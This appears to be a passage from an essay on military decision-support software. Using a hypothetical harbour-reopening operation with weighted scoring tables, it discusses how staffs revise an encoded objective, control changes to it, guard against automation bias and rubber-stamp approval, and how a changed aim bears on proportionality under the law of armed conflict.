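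Reframing means reconsidering both the problem and the aim. *Enabling Learning through the Assessment Process* (Willey, 2010) takes three conditions for reframing from the Army's planning manual of that year: a catastrophic change, a review that identifies a problem, and an assessment that challenges the staff's understanding of the existing problem. A more recent summary of Army doctrine, The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, says a commander may reframe if the general approach is no longer feasible or acceptable within the higher commander's intent, or if the environment changes significantly. The staff then revisit their earlier hypotheses and decisions, and may have to restart planning from the beginning.

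"Significantly" leaves a lot to judgement. A broken engine on the survey ship calls for a new schedule, but if the survey is on time and the talks are going well and still no more ships are unloading, the staff may have misunderstood what was keeping the port closed. A commander who keeps rejecting the top-ranked plan for reasons that the software does not score may be judging the plans by an aim that nobody has entered.

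Willey doubts that staff can detect such problems from linked measures of performance and effectiveness alone, because people in the area adapt to what the force does. He relies more on discussion within the staff, including minority views. This seems sensible at the harbour, where a junior officer who talks to the pilots every morning may know things that aren't in the weekly figures.

There is little evidence on how often staffs reframe. Willey examined doctrine and recommended further research on its use in current operations. U.S. Army observers reported in 2024 that units often lacked a process for adjusting the boundaries and control measures that organise a battle, and that sticking rigidly to the schedule of staff meetings made adapting harder. Units that struggle to move a boundary during a battle would probably find it even harder to reopen their aim, but this is an inference. The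 observations concern changes to plans, and "often" doesn't give a rate, so they can't show whether staffs reframe too rarely or how many operations would have gone better if staffs had reframed.

### Day 20 at the harbour

Suppose the governments have let the commander plan with provisional weights for relief, safety and the ceasefire in the ratio 5:4:5. Negotiated passage then scores 0.629, clearance 0.621 and the escorts 0.543, so she has been pursuing negotiation. On day 20 she learns that the port's administration is collapsing. Its clerks and pilots have not been paid and are staying home. Two relief ships are waiting at anchor, although both parties have agreed to let them in.

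The staff mentioned a port authority able to run traffic without foreign warships in their draft end state, but they didn't make this an attribute because the authority was working when they drew up the table. They now add it, with a score of 0 if the port stops functioning and 1 if it can handle all its traffic unaided. Clearance scores highest because the force would hire the port's own pilots and clerks to support the work. Under the escort plan, naval officers would take over most of their jobs.

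| Attribute | Weight | Escort now | Clear first | Negotiated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief delivered | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Durability of the ceasefire | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Port administration | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **0.44** | **0.645** | **0.56** |

Clearance now leads negotiation by 0.085. If each day of delay lowers a plan's score by 0.01, as in the earlier example, changing plans is worthwhile as long as it adds no more than eight days. The table keeps the original scores to isolate the effect of the new attribute. A real staff would rescore what remains of each plan, since a decision on day 20 cannot change the first 19 days.

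The governments don't have to agree on the weight of 0.30, because adding the attribute matters much more than getting its weight exactly right. If the other three weights stay in the same ratio, clearance ranks above negotiation once saving the port's administration is worth more than about 670 tonnes of relief, a weight of only 0.02.

The new attribute may also settle an old dispute. Suppose the port's administration gets a weight of 0.30 under each of the three original readings, and the other weights are reduced in proportion. Clearance then ranks first under all three. It scores 0.616 to the escorts' 0.536 under the relief-first reading, and 0.644 to negotiation's 0.54 under the balanced one. Under the ceasefire-first reading it leads negotiation by only 0.644 to 0.638, so a small change in the scores could put negotiation first and revive the dispute.

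As with the port's fuel tanks, no range of weights on the original attributes represented this concern. Clearance could rank first under some of those weights, but not because of this concern. If one version of the clearance plan employed the port's staff and another brought in foreign contractors, but both delivered the same relief, hurt the same number of people and had the same effect on the ceasefire, every weighting of the original three attributes would give them equal scores.

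### Controlling changes to the objective

An encoded objective needs a record of every version, who changed it and why, similar to the records engineers keep for shared software. The procedure below builds on what armed forces already do with plans, but applying it to a scoring rule is a proposal.

| Part | Documented practice for plans | Proposal for an encoded objective |
|---|---|---|
| Dated and signed objective | Staffs issue changes as orders | Give each version of the attributes, weights and constraints a number, a date, an expiry date and a signature |
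| Recorded assumptions | ALSSA recommends recording the staff's questions, assumptions and reasoning, and reviewing them periodically | Record why the staff left out each attribute they considered |
| Triggers for review | Plans contain decision points, and assessors agree on thresholds in advance | Open a review when an assumption fails or the commander repeatedly overrides the ranking |
| Named authority | NATO has a formal policy for approving, reviewing, revising and cancelling plans | Name the person or body that may sign each kind of change |
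| Rerun | Assessors revise their own plan when the operation's plan changes | Rescore earlier recommendations and list those that would now be different |

At the harbour, the record could have included the assumption "The port authority is functioning", with a trigger such as fewer than half its pilots reporting for work three days in a row. That might have started a review a week earlier. The staff can't write a trigger for something they haven't thought of, so they also need a regular meeting to ask what the governments would hate to lose and check the answers against the list of attributes.

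The authority required to change the objective should depend on the kind of change. Requiring the governments to approve every adjustment would bring the staff's work to a halt, but if any officer could make any change, someone could alter the purpose of the operation by moving a slider.

| Change | Who signs | What the software reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in an aim within the commander's delegated authority | The commander | Comparisons that the old version left open |
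| Moving a weight within its agreed range | The commander | All saved plans |
| Moving a weight outside its range | The governments | All saved plans |
| Adding an attribute | The governments, though the commander may add it provisionally | All saved plans, including those the software had deleted |
| Replacing the aim | The governments | Everything, starting with a new search for plans |

On day 20, the commander could provisionally add the port's administration to the objective and send her governments two rankings, one with the addition and one without, so that they could see what their approval would change.

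The software has to keep the plans it rules out, because a new attribute can make them worth considering again. It had ruled out the unescorted convoy, with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, because the escort plan dominated it. But a port without warships at the quay might keep more of its own staff at work. If the unescorted convoy scores 0.6 for port administration, its new total is 0.515, compared with 0.44 for the escort plan. The escort plan then no longer dominates it, although clearance still has a higher total than either.

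When the software is rerun with a revised objective, it should separate recommendations already under way from those nobody has acted on, which it can withdraw. People have to decide whether to continue the actions under way, because a ship halfway up a channel, for example, may be safer continuing than turning round.

Someone also has to translate a government's decision into attributes and weights. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call the people who connect developers with users "integrators". They observe that, in decisions to go to war, users often can't say in advance what they want from an AI system beyond good advice. An integrator can help the harbour commander describe the new concern precisely, but should not authorise the change.

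### How revision fails

Faster software can do more work towards the wrong objective. In the Air Force's MASH experiment, people using software handled 5 or 6 tasks an hour instead of 1. If a headquarters works around the clock at that pace while its governments take two days to approve a new objective, it will complete about 260 tasks under the old one, compared with 48 at the slower pace. Stopping all work for those two days could do more harm than continuing. A better approach is to have the software rank plans under both the old and proposed objectives, and delay only the decisions for which the rankings differ.

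Staff may also accept the software's advice when they should reject it, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average and the others 85 per cent, although all had completed 20 hours of training in AI. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the errors lowered the doctors' scores on them by more than 20 percentage points.

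Citing earlier research, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. That is alarming, but an acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many people would have made the same mistake without the software. The trial with doctors had a comparison group, but the trial was small and tested individuals rather than a military staff whose members can argue with each other.

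Better software may not solve the problem. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it closely. After 19 days of sensible rankings, the staff at the harbour would have little reason to suspect on day 20 that the table was missing a row.

Both of these figures concern advice that is right or wrong. Deferring to the software's framing is harder to detect, because a staff could check every number in the table, reject the top-ranked plan and still never think of the port's clerks. The Army strategists who overlooked Taiwan in the 2025 exercise may have had this problem, though nobody tested whether they would have remembered it without the software. Researchers could test for it by having some staffs list what matters before they see the software's attributes and others afterwards. A headquarters can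 have its staff write the list first without waiting for the results, which would take a few minutes.

Requiring a person to approve each recommendation offers limited protection, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. Witnesses made this point to Congress in September, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that approval can become a "rubber stamp". The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge the software's output and have enough time to do so. It notes that armed forces already recognise that deliberately slowing down, or "tactical patience", can reduce civilian casualties.

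Sometimes the aim changes but nobody records it. Suppose a minister calls the commander on day 12 and says that the crews' safety now matters more than the schedule. The commander tells her operations officer, who raises the weight on safety. The supply officer, who wasn't in the room, keeps loading ships to the old schedule. When the staff review their decisions on day 20, they can't tell whether a recommendation changed because the mines moved or because someone changed the weight. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose command records that log possible bias, and audits that produce an accountable written record of a commander's reasoning. Either would help here if officers had time to keep it up.

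If the procedure for changing the objective is too slow, people will be tempted to work around it. The commander should therefore be able to make an urgent change orally. The software should mark the change as provisional and cancel it after a day unless someone with the authority to approve it signs. Automatic cancellation could be dangerous if the signature is merely late, so the software should first warn the commander which recommendations will change.

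### Proportionality and military advantage

A change of objective can also make an attack unlawful by reducing its military advantage. The rule of proportionality in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The ICRC insists that people must make this judgement and that no technical indicator can replace it.

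The advantage an attack offers depends partly on the operation's aim. Suppose a force plans to destroy a bridge to keep enemy reinforcements from reaching a town it intends to capture, and it expects the attack to kill several civilians. If the government then decides not to capture the town, destroying the bridge may offer very little advantage, but the expected harm is the same. In the 2026 Iran war, the advantage of striking a coastal radar could differ depending on whether the aim was to destroy missile factories or reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Protocol requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, even if the attack was approved earlier.

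Lawyers and governments disagree about how broadly to interpret "advantage". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets it narrowly, saying that the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close" and that planners should disregard benefits that appear only in the long term. This bases the judgement on results that a commander can reasonably foresee, but it is hard to apply to attacks whose benefits arise elsewhere. In 1944, for example, the Allies bombed targets around Calais partly to make the Germans expect a landing there, but the resulting advantage was in Normandy.

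Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that advantage means the advantage expected from the whole attack, not only from its separate parts. On this interpretation, planners may assess strikes on three bridges together if destroying only one would achieve nothing. They still have to decide where one attack ends and the next begins. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court refers to "overall" military advantage and makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". The ICRC maintained that "overall" did not change the existing rule.

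The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, goes further in the Defense Department's manual on the law of war, which allows planners to consider military advantage in the context of the whole war strategy. This accommodates deception and long campaigns. Critics can reply that almost any number of civilian deaths may look small next to winning a war, so the rule might restrain very little.

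A change of aim matters more when a headquarters interprets the benefits of an attack broadly. If its government changes strategy, a headquarters that counts only an attack's effects over the next few days may have to reconsider just a handful of pending strikes, while one that justifies each strike by its contribution to the whole strategy has to reconsider them all. Planners who want the freedom of a broad interpretation therefore need a reliable record of which objective each assessment relied on.

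The software's total score cannot be used to measure military advantage under any of these views. At the harbour, the score combines relief, safety, the ceasefire and the port's administration. These are mostly humanitarian and political benefits, and under the law, only military advantage can be weighed against civilian harm. When the objective changes, the software can find all pending attacks whose assessments cite the old version and suspend the approval of each one until a commander, with legal advice, has reassessed it.
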